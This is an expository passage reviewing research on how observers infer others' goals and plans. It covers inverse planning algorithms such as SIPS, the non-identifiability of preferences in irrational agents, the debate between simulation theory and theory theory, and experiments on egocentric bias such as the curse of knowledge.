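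Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, combine the two in an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. Its actor starts by drawing a search budget at random, which is the number of states it will explore before it moves. With the settings in the main tests, the average budget is 38 states. The actor then runs a noisy version of A* search, in which it picks the next state s to explore with probability:

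P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

Here f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus the estimated cost from s to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. This γ is separate from the earlier ones. If two states have estimated totals of 10 and 11 and γ is 0.5, the actor explores the first with probability 0.88. When the budget runs out, the actor follows its partial plan to the last state it selected. It replans only when it reaches that state or something unexpected happens.

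The observer keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It updates them as it watches:

1. It draws goals at random, with more probable goals coming up more often.
2. When the actor moves, the observer extends only those plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation.
3. It raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the move and lowers the weight of the others.
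4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it drops weak ones and copies strong ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal or revise a plan from the point where it stopped matching the actor's path.

The total weight on each goal is the observer's estimate of its probability. Suppose the observer at the earlier junction has five hypotheses for goal A and five for goal B, all with equal weight. Four of the A plans and one of the B plans go around the wall. If the actor goes around, the other five hypotheses lose nearly all their weight, and A ends up with a probability of about 0.8. Another random draw of ten plans could give a different answer because the observer doesn't work out every possibility.

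Assuming that the actor plans a little at a time also saves the observer work, because the observer can plan the same way. If actors planned their whole route in advance, the observer would need a complete plan for each goal before the first move.

SIPS can explain mistakes that would make no sense if the actor planned perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it in mazes where an actor wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one maze, the actor uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem, although it should have collected two other keys first, and can then no longer reach the gem. A perfect planner that wanted the blue gem would almost never do this, but an actor with a small planning budget might, especially if it estimates distances as though the doors were open. SIPS therefore infers that the actor wants the blue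 gem.

In another maze, the actor walks some way, then turns back for a second key. SIPS at first favours the yellow gem, then switches to the blue one, as people do. A softmax model with a complete plan for each goal continues to favour yellow, because it assigns a fairly high probability to the actor turning back by mistake. In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, the correlation with average human judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the softmax model.

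How much computation SIPS saves depends on the size of the problem. In the gem mazes, which have about 100,000 states, value iteration did not finish within its limit of 250,000 updates and did no better than chance. Three quarters of the way through each path, SIPS ranked the correct goal first 74% of the time, and it took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for value iteration. But in a taxi problem with only 125 states, value iteration was faster and was right 92% of the time at the same point, compared with 67% for SIPS. SIPS also had an advantage in the comparison because its own model of the actor had generated the imperfect paths. On paths from five people, it still ranked the correct gem first 79% of the time.

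### How people judge actors who make mistakes

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested this account on more people and added two kinds of mistake. Their actor can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by trying to spell "paer" instead of "pear", and it can make a mistake while carrying out a good plan.

In the first experiment, 18 people whose answers passed the checks watched 16 paths through gem mazes. In one, the actor wasted a key and could no longer reach the red gem. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would fail. The softmax model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the actor could still reach without a key. Across all the paths, the full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87.

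In the second experiment, 27 people watched an actor stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the actor stacked "paer", participants inferred "pear", but the softmax model rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from there. The full model's overall correlation was 0.86. However, the softmax model did slightly better on slips in the mazes and did well on short-sighted plans in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that those plans went wrong for only one or two moves, so random noise could explain them. A model of limited planning is therefore most useful for mistakes that last long enough to look deliberate.

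People did not always notice the mistakes they allowed for. When asked afterwards, they detected 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% in the block task. An observer can apparently make sense of a poor plan without being able to identify the mistake in it.

These results suggest that people expect others to plan imperfectly, but they are much weaker evidence that people save effort on their own inferences. The model achieved its close match by using 300 hypotheses at a time in the mazes and 500 in the block task, and the researchers averaged ten runs. A person is unlikely to consider that many hypotheses at once.

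### Guessing words without a list

People in Alanqary and colleagues' block task chose from five words, so they did not have to think of any goals themselves. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list and told 100 participants that the actor might be spelling any English word of three to eight letters. Each participant saw 8 of 16 scenarios, typed guesses as the tower grew, and could delete guesses that no longer seemed likely. Depending on the scenario, the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words.

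An extension of SIPS proposes goals from cues and then filters them by planning. A simple model of English spelling generates a word that would complete the tower the actor has just built. If that tower does not look like part of a word, the model treats the last move as a possible attempt to reach a block underneath. The planner then checks how well each proposed word explains all the moves so far. If the actor has stacked "ink", "pink" is an obvious guess. If the actor then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the actor would have to take the T off again.

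The number of hypotheses the observer keeps, N, ranged from 2 to 50. One comparison model used only the cues, without checking the suggestions by planning. The other, exact inference, planned for every possible word from the start.

The researchers compared a model with people by measuring the overlap between their probabilities. They added up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and divided by the sum of the larger ones, so identical answers would score 1. If people split evenly between "take" and "make" while a model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the overlap is (0.5 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.54.

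| | Overlap with people's guesses | Seconds per observed action |
|---|---|---|
| Cues and planning | 0.33–0.36 | 0.08 with N = 2 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 7.31 |
| Cues alone | 0.30–0.32 | 0.0004 with N = 2 |
| One half of the participants against the other | 0.44 | |

The combined model matched people best with two hypotheses (N = 2), with an overlap of about 0.35. At that setting, its guesses also varied between runs about as much as guesses varied between people. But the differences between the three models are small, and all three overlap with people much less than people overlap with each other. The combined model's lead also depends on which cues it uses. When it completed a randomly chosen tower instead of using the actor's latest moves, its overlap at N = 2 fell to 0.294, below that of exact inference.

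The models differ more clearly when the four types of scenario are compared. In one type, some words fit the letters but not the actor's moves. For example, when the actor put an M on an F, people and both planning models gave "take" a higher probability than "make" or "fake", but the cue-only model did not. In these scenarios, people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than the cue-only model.

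Exact inference matched people's judgments less well when the early moves were misleading or the obvious completion was correct. People quickly settled on words that completed the first few letters, while exact inference remained uncertain. In one scenario with misleading early moves, people's guesses stayed on "atom" and "custom" for some time, as did those of the combined model with two hypotheses. Exact inference also differed from people on longer or less common words. For "chump", it gave the word a substantial probability two moves before the end, but most people thought of it only at the last move.

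So people probably do not consider every possible word and plan for each. They reject words that fit the letters but not the moves, which suggests that they do some planning, and exact inference matched them better when its planner had a larger search budget. A rule could also explain some of these rejections. An observer who assumes that nobody buries a letter they still need would reject "pink" without planning. The study did not test such a rule, so it does not show how much of the filtering requires a planner.

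### Plans that are easy to foresee

Besides thinking of possible goals, an observer may have to consider many ways to reach each one. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, propose that observers consider only the plans they can easily foresee. In their experiment, 47 people saw some of the path an actor took across a grid to collect coloured parts, then rated which of four products the actor was trying to make. The grid held several copies of each part, so the actor could make the same product in many ways.

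Full inverse planning judges each complete plan by how well the actor's path fits it. Nakahashi and Yamada's alternative gives more weight to plans that the actor could finish with little further effort from its current position. Suppose the actor has strayed from the best route to an orange product but now stands beside the last orange part. Under full inverse planning, the wasted steps count against orange, while an observer who gives more weight to the remaining work may still expect it.

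The correlation with people's ratings was 0.916 for the alternative and 0.765 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning matched people less well when the actor had more types of part left to collect, and therefore more ways to continue, but the alternative's fit did not decline. The researchers designed the nine tasks to make the two models disagree, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary situations. A few participants matched full inverse planning better than the alternative. Both models calculate the costs of future routes, so the bias concerns which plans people consider and does not show that they predict without planning.

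### When watching is worth the trouble

An observer can also save effort by not watching. In Ying and colleagues' 2025 treasure-hunt game, players often need an amulet from one of several wizards, and another agent knows which wizard has it. The 222 participants could pay to see that agent's next move or explore on their own. In one map, they watched for 2.9 moves on average, until the agent's direction showed which wizard had the amulet. With two more wizards on the map, participants watched for 7.0 moves. In another map, they stopped after 3.9 moves, when it became clear that the agent wanted a different treasure and would not lead them to the amulet.

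Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, extended the game to several agents, some less knowledgeable than others. Their model calculates the expected cost of watching an agent:

expected cost of watching = Σ p × (c × T + C)

The sum runs over hypotheses about the agent's goal and beliefs, each with probability p. T is the number of moves the player would watch under that hypothesis, c is the cost of watching each move, and C is the cost of the player's own plan afterwards. The player watches if the sum is lower than the cost of acting now.

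Suppose exploring alone would cost the player 12, and watching the other agent make three moves first costs 1.5. If the agent wants the same amulet, watching reduces the player's remaining cost to 6. Otherwise it stays at 12. If the probability that the agent wants the amulet is 0.5, the expected cost of watching first is 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 13.5 = 10.5, so the player should watch. If the probability is 0.2, the expected cost is 12.3, so the player should explore alone.

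Across the four experiments, the model's correlation with how long people watched was between 0.90 and 0.95. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.66 for a version that compared costs but left out the agent's goals and beliefs, and 0.06 for a version that modeled the agent's mind but left out the player's cost of exploring alone.

People therefore seem to watch others when they expect to learn something useful. But the game penalizes watching, while the model includes no penalty for thinking. To decide whether watching is worthwhile, the model first simulates what the agent would do under each hypothesis. The experiments show that people are selective about whom they watch, but don't show whether people plan less as a result.

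### An odd goal or a poor planner

Once an observer allows for poor planning, the same behaviour can have very different explanations. Someone who loses a chess game may have played badly or may have wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can never tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right.

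They describe an actor by a reward function R, which gives its preferences, and a planner p, which turns those preferences into behaviour. Their planner can be any rule at all, including one that compares nothing. This means that many pairs fit any given behaviour. For an actor who always goes around the wall at the junction, the possibilities include:

| What the actor wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
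| To reach A | It picks the best route |
| To stay away from A | It picks the worst route by its own standards |
| To go around the wall | It does whatever it likes best at that moment |
| Nothing | It goes around whatever its preferences are |

The actor who wants to stay away from A is an example of a general trick. Any planner p has an opposite planner −p that treats every reward as a penalty, so −p(R) = p(−R). If the preferences are reversed too, the two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) and the behaviour stays the same.

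Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that picks the worst option is about as short as one that picks the best. The explanations in which the actor wants nothing, or wants only to do what it does, are also short, because a program can build them directly from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a person to be longer, because it would also have to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate.

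This last step is a conjecture supported only by informal arguments. If brains produce behaviour by pursuing goals with limited planning, a description in those terms might also be the shortest one, even if it is complicated. That would rule out the explanations that only restate the behaviour, but not the reversed pair.

The problem is less serious for prediction. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such explanations "prediction-identical", meaning that they agree on everything the actor will ever do, so an observer who only wants to predict can use any of them. Real observers have seen only part of an actor's behaviour, and some explanations that fit what they have seen can make different predictions in new situations. If someone opens a shorter route to A through the gap, an actor who wants to reach A should take it, while one who likes going around the wall should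 not. The reversed pair would still predict the same behaviour as the sensible one. The difference between those two pairs matters to someone who wants to help the actor, because helping it reach A would be a mistake if it wanted to stay away.

Observers can also infer an actor's beliefs or goals by making assumptions about the actor. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the players wanted to win. An observer who instead assumes that actors are fairly competent can infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The expectation of efficient action that infants show in the detour experiments could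 be one such assumption.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) make the narrower assumption that actors run the same planning algorithm but stop after different amounts of computation. They infer each actor's computation budget together with its goal. A small budget is recognisable because the actor should do well when a goal is close and badly when it is far away. The model did at least as well as softmax models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant and predicting chess moves, and the budgets it inferred for chess players were related to their skill. It can separate goals from poor planning because it excludes actors who deliberately choose the worst option.

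An observer using such a model can still infer the wrong preferences if real actors differ too much from the model's assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exactly how far an actor can depart from each of the standard models before this happens.

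## Simulation theory: predicting others by using one's own decision-making

An observer has to assume something about how people plan before it can infer what they want, and it could use its own planner as a model. Simulation theory, the oldest form of the claim that prediction includes planning, holds that people predict what someone will do by pretending to be in that person's position and making the decision themselves.

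Simulation theory has roots in what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy in the eighteenth century. The modern version dates from 1986, when the philosopher Robert Gordon published an article on it and Jane Heal argued in *Replication and Functionalism* that people understand others by replicating their thinking.

### Running a decision off-line

In *The Mental Simulation Debate*, Davies (1994) quotes an example from Gordon's article in which someone wonders what they would do if they heard footsteps in the basement. They imagine hearing the footsteps but keep their other beliefs, including the beliefs that the noise probably means an intruder and that an intruder would be awful. Then they decide what to do. To predict a friend's reaction, they do the same after adjusting for relevant differences. For instance, if the friend has a lodger in the basement, the footsteps are no cause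 for alarm.

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, who reject the theory, give a clear account of the mechanism it needs. Normally a person's decision-making system takes in their beliefs and desires, works out what to do, and passes the decision to the systems that control movement. To simulate someone else, the observer would:

1. disconnect the decision-making system from the control of movement, which simulation theorists call taking it off-line;
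2. feed in pretend beliefs and desires that match the actor's;
3. let the system reach a decision in the usual way;
4. expect the actor to make that decision, instead of acting on it.

Stich and Nichols compare simulation to testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, which lets an engineer find out how the plane will behave without calculating it from aerodynamic theory. In *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989), a work on how people form judgments about each other's minds, Alvin Goldman gave two conditions for success. The observer's process must be the same as the actor's, or similar enough, and it must start from matching states. The observer does not need to know how the process works.

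Goldman and Gordon disagree about the last step of simulation, in which the observer attributes a mental state to the actor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), in Goldman's 2006 version the observer looks inward, recognises the simulated state as a decision or a belief, and then attributes it to the actor. Gordon thinks the observer doesn't need to look inward. On his account, an observer can find out whether Tom believes that a dog enjoys television by imagining being Tom and asking, from Tom's point of view, whether the dog enjoys it.

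Simulation can also explain actions that have already happened. If a stranger in a restaurant speaks to some diners in a foreign language, the diners can try out different pairs of beliefs and desires until one leads them to the same decision. The stranger may have a question and think the diners speak only that language, or may want to impress them or make them laugh. If the stranger is dour, the last explanation is unlikely. Gordon adds that people prefer the explanation that requires the least pretending. This is close to inverse planning without the mathematics. The pairs are the hypotheses, the decision-making system produces the action expected from each, and the preference for less pretending acts as a prior.

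### Theory theory

The rival view, theory theory, is that people predict others by applying a body of knowledge about minds. This knowledge might include the law that, other things being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide to take that action. Most people could not state such laws, just as most speakers cannot state the rules of their grammar. Some theory theorists think children build up this knowledge from evidence, much as scientists do, while others think much of it is innate.

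Goldman objected that philosophers' attempts to write down the laws of folk psychology had produced only a few vague or inaccurate ones. Stich and Nichols answered that linguists had no good grammar for any natural language after three decades of work, although speakers obviously know the grammar of their own language. They also used "theory" to mean any stored body of information about a subject, including the connection strengths in a neural network. By this definition, an observer could have a theory of minds that contains no laws.

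Simulation theorists argue that their account requires less mental machinery, because people already need a decision-making system and can reuse it to predict others. Stich and Nichols reply that simulation requires extra machinery to disconnect the system, supply pretend inputs and interpret the results. An observer with a theory of minds could apply it with the same reasoning that people already use to predict physical objects. Neither side can gain much from this argument without knowing how much machinery each method requires.

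### Heal's argument from subject matter

Heal has a stronger argument, which does not depend on economy. In outline, Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, reasons as follows:

1. To predict what someone will conclude or decide, an observer has to work out where that person's thoughts lead.
2. Where they lead depends on what they are about, and on which other facts are relevant.
3. No theory that people could know specifies all of this in advance.
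4. So the observer has to think about the same subject as the actor.

Suppose the neighbour who catches the 8.15 train finds it cancelled. A general law about minds implies that she will do whatever she thinks will get her to work. To predict what she will do, an observer has to consider when the next bus leaves, whether she could work from home, and whether the snow that stopped the train has also stopped the buses. These are facts about transport and weather, and the observer has to think about them much as she does.

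The premise most open to doubt is that no knowable theory could cover all this. Heal supports it with the frame problem, the difficulty AI researchers have had in specifying which facts a system can safely ignore when making a decision. If theory theory is right, young children have tacitly solved this problem. But Heal admits she has not shown that such a theory is impossible. Her argument also counts more against a short list of laws than against a vast store of learned regularities, which Stich and Nichols would still call a theory.

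Where the argument succeeds, it supports the view that the predictor contains a planner, because thinking through the neighbour's problem includes comparing her options. It does not show that observers use this same planner to make their own decisions. Heal imagines a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones, and she sees no reason to deny that the second mechanism simulates. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that a single mechanism would be simpler, and that separate ones would make it hard to explain why people's real beliefs influence their imagined decisions.

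The argument also applies only to reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heal accepts that predicting how a drug will affect a person's mind requires knowing about the drug, because its effects do not follow from the person's thoughts.

### When the observer cannot solve the problem

If Heal is right, an observer who cannot think through the actor's problem should have trouble predicting the actor's answer, and this is often true. *Rethinking Co-cognition* (Nichols and Stich, 1998) accepts that if Nichols is about to add 123, 456 and 789, the obvious way for Stich to predict his answer is to do the sum. Someone who cannot add could predict that Nichols will get it right, but not that he will say 1,368. Similarly, an observer who cannot find the way through a maze can predict that an actor with a map will reach the exit, but not which way the actor will turn at each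 junction.

Nichols and Stich also describe a case in which the observer infers one of the actor's beliefs without understanding her thoughts. Pam follows a New Age religion whose vocabulary means nothing to Jack. After hearing three of her beliefs about a man called Sam, Jack cannot tell whether she also thinks Sam will lose something called his "Clear". After hearing four more beliefs, which connect the strange terms to one another, he can work out that she does.

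Heal replied that Jack still understands the logical form of Pam's beliefs. Nichols and Stich therefore invented another believer, Cam, whose sect uses logical connectives that Jack does not understand either. Jack knows only that members who hold a belief of one form for more than three days come to hold a belief of another form. He can use this rule to predict one of Cam's new beliefs without understanding any part of it.

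Jack can predict a thinker without thinking about the same subject, but only because someone has given him rules that cover a handful of beliefs. Nobody has a comparable list for a neighbour whose train is cancelled. Nichols and Stich accept that people routinely think about the same subject as the person they are predicting, and would usually fail if they could not. They consider this too obvious to need defending. It matters for whether prediction requires a planner, because it means that rules like Jack's can replace an observer's own reasoning only if the observer has enough of them.

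### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Some philosophers doubt that simulation theory really differs from theory-theory. Dennett argued that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind can only draw on what they know about physics, and that imagining being another person likewise depends on what they know about people. Goldman and Heal answered that another person, unlike a bridge, has a mind similar to the observer's, so the observer can use their own mind to predict what the other person will do.

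Davies describes a version of the worry that this answer does not remove. On his account, someone tacitly knows a theory if they have a separate component for each of its principles, and each component leads from premises to conclusions as its principle does. Changing one component changes all the conclusions that depend on it. A decision-making system could have this structure, and an observer who used it to predict others would then tacitly know a theory of decisions simply by having the system.

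Heal imagines someone who could unhook their own heart, feed it pretend inputs and use the result to predict how another person's heart will respond to climbing three flights of stairs. The heart's size, layout and muscle would each contribute to the predictions, just as separate principles do in a theory of hearts. She concludes that this person would have a tacit theory of the heart.

Davies tries to distinguish the theories by specifying what the observer imagines. An observer might imagine "I believe that it is raining" and "I want to stay dry", and conclude "I intend to take an umbrella". These thoughts are about mental states, so the mechanism that connects them could embody a theory of minds. If the observer just imagines that it is raining and reasons from there, the thoughts are about the weather, and the mechanism that connects them does not embody a theory of minds.

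Heal objects that the process still starts with a thought about what the actor believes and ends with one about what the actor will do. Her solution is to ask about abilities instead of mechanisms. Theory theorists hold that people could have the ability to think about thoughts separately from the ability to think about what those thoughts concern. Heal holds that the first ability is an extension of the second and so cannot be separate from it, however one defines tacit knowledge. Davies and Tony Stone also rejected the collapse when they returned to the problem in 2001.

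The danger of collapse may be greater for planning than for other kinds of reasoning. In *Simulation, Collapse and Humean Motivation*, Ravenscroft finds little risk when an observer simulates reasoning about what is true. He finds a very great risk when the observer simulates decisions, if, as he believes, an action requires a desire as well as a belief. A plausible reason is that decision rules have to refer to what someone wants, unlike rules for reasoning about the weather.

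According to Stich and Nichols, simulation theory is correct if observers predict others with their own decision-making system, even if that system works by applying a theory of decisions. If observers instead use information stored elsewhere, theory theory is correct. Davies points out that a theory theorist might then have to claim that people have two copies of the same theory, one for making their own decisions and one for interpreting others.

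If both copies work out which actions serve a goal, they differ only in whether the planner is shared or dedicated, and the predictor contains a planner either way. Heal doubts that much in the philosophy of mind depends on this difference, but it is clearer than the distinction between simulation and theory for describing what a predictor contains.

### Shared and dedicated planners in inverse planning

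The inverse-planning equations work with either kind of planner because they use only the planner's costs. In a computer program, the difference could be as small as whether two parts call the same planning routine or each have their own copy.

Baker and colleagues (2009) left open whether an observer works by "inverting one's own planning process", as on a simulation account, or by "inverting a causal theory of rational action", as on a theory-based account. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, thinks that only the first should be called inverse planning, and calls the second "inverse plan-theorizing". He argues that a brain that already has a planner would waste resources by also storing a model of one. He also cites evidence that watching someone else move interferes with one's own movements, which suggests that the two tasks compete for the same machinery.

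The argument that a second planner would be wasteful is weaker than it looks. Gordon expects the shared planner to run in both directions at once, since people can keep acting while they watch others. It would then have to evaluate several possible goals for the actor while planning for a different goal for the observer, without mixing them up. A second planner would take up more of the brain but would avoid this problem.

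The two arrangements should produce different errors when the observer and actor are unlike each other:

| They differ in | If the observer uses a shared planner | If the observer uses a dedicated planner |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | It cannot foresee a plan that it could not find itself, and practice at planning should also improve its predictions | It may predict plans better or worse than it makes them, and practice at one need not help the other |
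| Knowledge | What it knows affects its predictions unless it sets that knowledge aside | Its errors depend on what it has recorded about the actor's knowledge |
| Taste | Its predictions lean towards what it would choose | Its errors can lean in any direction |

Suppose two food trucks are equally close. The actor values a Lebanese lunch at 6 and a Korean one at 4, and the observer has the opposite preferences. With β = 1, the actor will choose Lebanese food with probability 0.88. An observer that runs its own planner with its own preferences will predict 0.12. If it adjusts halfway toward the actor's preferences, both lunches are worth 5 and it will predict 0.5. If it adjusts fully, this shared planner gives 0.88, as does a dedicated planner with an accurate record of the actor's preferences.

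Skill is harder to adjust for when the predictor is less skilled than the person being predicted. An expert can predict a beginner by using their own planner and stopping the search early or ignoring a shortcut, but a beginner can't adjust their planner to match an expert's skill. Gordon's 1986 article mentions chess players who imagine the board from their opponent's side and decide what to play. A weak player who does this against a strong one will usually come up with a weak player's move.

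If observers predict others by using their own planner, their predictions should also reproduce decision-making habits they have never noticed. Stich and Nichols argue that people often fail to foresee such habits in others, which counts against simulation.

Errors about knowledge are harder to interpret. Gordon argues that people normally treat facts as common to everyone, so they would say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle in her path, not because she believed there was one. He takes this as a sign of a shared planner, which observers run on the same inputs for others as for themselves unless something forces a correction. But a dedicated planner could start from the same assumption. Nichols and Stich think that in any serious version of theory theory, observers will attribute their own beliefs to others by default. An observer who wrongly assumes that the actor knows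 about a road closure could therefore have either kind of planner. The error is better evidence for a shared planner if the observer has just heard that the actor does not know about the closure and still predicts a detour.

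## Egocentric errors as evidence for simulation

If an observer knows that an actor has not heard about a road closure but still predicts a detour, the observer is projecting their own knowledge onto the actor. Psychologists call this egocentric bias, and people also show it with tastes and feelings. Goldman treated such errors as evidence for simulation. To simulate someone accurately, observers have to keep their own beliefs and desires out of the process, and Goldman called it quarantine failure when they don't.

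A shared planner seems prone to egocentric errors because it normally runs on the observer's own beliefs and desires. But these errors support simulation only if they are less likely under the alternatives. If a shared planner would produce an egocentric error with probability 0.9 and a dedicated planner with probability 0.6, seeing the error multiplies the odds of a shared planner by 1.5. If both probabilities are 0.9, the error doesn't change the odds.

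### Knowledge that is hard to set aside

In 1989 Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber published an experiment on the curse of knowledge, the difficulty informed people have in judging what less informed people think. One group predicted companies' earnings from past records. A second group, who knew the actual earnings, estimated the first group's predictions. The second group's estimates leaned towards the actual earnings, although ignoring those figures would have earned them more money. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half.

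Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, looked for the same bias using a story in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each of four containers. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave red 34% on average, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it was no longer in the blue one. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container, which stood somewhere else, had no significant effect on the rating for purple. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowing where the violin is biases people's predictions when Vicki might plausibly look there.

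This looks like an almost pure case of quarantine failure, but the effect is small. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the task in seven experiments with 3,074 participants. The difference between knowing and not knowing was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study, which had only about 50 people per condition. In two of the seven experiments, participants also gave red a higher average rating when they knew the violin was in the purple container than when they did not know its location, which a leak of their knowledge cannot explain.

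Foulds, Khudiakova and Surtees (2026), in *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, gave the violin task to 168 students and found no significant effect of knowing where the violin was. By itself, this is only weak evidence against the effect, because the study had 84 people per condition. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt calculated that a study would need 394 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found.

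Mouse tracking, a more sensitive measure, also failed to show the bias. O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, point out that slow answers about false beliefs are weak evidence of it, because people also slow down when they report reality in a scene where someone else is mistaken. Keeping two conflicting versions of events in mind may be enough to cause the delay. Their participants used a computer mouse to indicate where an agent thought some keys were. If their own knowledge had biased them, the cursor should have curved towards the true location on its way to the right answer. It did not in any of the three experiments.

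Adults make larger errors in the director task, which Keysar, Lin and Barr used in 2003. A director tells the participant to move objects around a grid, but cannot see some of the objects. When the director asks for "the tape", meaning a cassette, the participant should ignore a roll of sticky tape that only the participant knows about. About seven in ten participants tried to move the hidden roll at least once. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task reliably tests whether people use theory of mind in communication. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that participants may simply overlook the relevance of the director's view, in which case their errors would come from not simulating the director at all, rather than from simulating the director badly.

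Epley and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people estimate another person's perspective by starting from their own and adjusting it until the result seems plausible. In their experiments, time pressure increased egocentric errors and rewards for accuracy reduced them. A shared planner would produce the same pattern if the observer corrected its inputs one at a time. But so would estimating a stranger's salary by starting from one's own, which requires only that salary and a rough idea of how the stranger differs, with no planner involved.

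### Resemblance as a reasonable assumption

Ross and colleagues asked students in the 1970s whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT", and what share of other students they thought would agree. Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, report that students who agreed expected an average of 60% of others to agree, while students who refused expected 27%. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Short and Riggs ask what could be stronger evidence for simulation than people overestimating how similar others are to them.

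Dawes answered in 1989 that the two groups need not be making a mistake. A student's own choice is a piece of evidence about students. Suppose that, before deciding, a student considers every possible share of agreement equally likely. After seeing n people choose, k of whom agreed, the student's best estimate of the share is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If the only choice the student knows is their own, the estimate is 2/3 for someone who agreed and 1/3 for someone who refused. This gap of 33 percentage points is the same as the one between 60% and 27%. Statistical inference alone can therefore produce a false consensus effect of this size, without the observer simulating anyone's decision-making.

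Dawes's account also implies that a student's own choice should count for no more than anyone else's. If students then see ten others split evenly between the two options, the estimates become 7/13 and 6/13, and the gap shrinks to about 8 percentage points. Krueger and Clement later found that people still give their own choice more weight than a stranger's, so part of the effect is a real error. That error may not come from simulation, because someone who reasons from a sample can also give one member too much weight.

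This statistical defence does not work for every egocentric error. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water and say whether thirst or hunger would bother the hikers more. Before exercising, 61% said thirst, and after exercising 92% did. Having just exercised is no evidence of which would bother the hikers more. Similarly, participants who know the violin's location also know that Vicki was out of the room when it moved, so their knowledge is no evidence of hers.

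A theory theorist can explain these cases without simulation. Wallin (2011), in *Is egocentric bias evidence for simulation theory*, argues that observers who don't simulate could still be egocentric, either because they use quick heuristics or because their own beliefs are informative about other people's. Wallin considers these explanations as simple and consistent as the simulationist one. In the hiker example, thirst may remind people of everything they know about being thirsty, and a theory user would then give that knowledge too much weight.

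Short and Riggs reply that simulation explains the bias without an extra rule, since a simulation starts from the observer's own beliefs, while a theory needs a rule to copy them. They add, following Nichols and Stich, that copying would cause chaos when some of the copied beliefs contradict what the actor believes. But a simulator has to deal with the same contradictions. Observers have to remove the belief that the violin is in the red container, along with anything they have inferred from it, whether they copy their beliefs into a model of Vicki or into their own planner.

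Studies of children and older people give mixed support to the single-leak explanation, in which egocentric errors come from a failure to set one's own knowledge aside. In Birch and Bloom's *Children Are Cursed*, children aged three to five overestimated what another person knew when they knew more themselves, but did not underestimate it when they knew less. A simple rule that others resemble oneself should produce errors in both directions. A leak fits better, because a child who does not know something has no knowledge to leak. However, *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) reports that errors about false beliefs did not correlate with hindsight bias, the tendency to think after learning an answer that one knew it all along. If both came from the same failure, people who made more of one error should have made more of the other, unless the measurements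 were too noisy to show it.

Even if a leak were proven, it would not show whether the planner is shared or dedicated. As with the road closure, a dedicated planner that started from the wrong belief about what Vicki knows would make the same error as a shared one.

### When the other person's view intrudes

People also make the reverse error, called altercentric bias, in which someone else's perspective affects their judgments about their own. In a task from Samson and colleagues, participants took longer to report how many dots they could see when a cartoon figure in the room could see a different number.

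In *Under influence*, de Vignemont and Mercier argue that simulation can also explain errors in which another person's belief affects the observer's own judgment, even though simulation treats the observer's own mind as the starting point. If people use the same machinery for themselves and for others, they can lose track of whose belief is whose, and the confusion can go either way. This is plausible, but two separate systems could also interfere with each other in both directions if they competed to control the same response.

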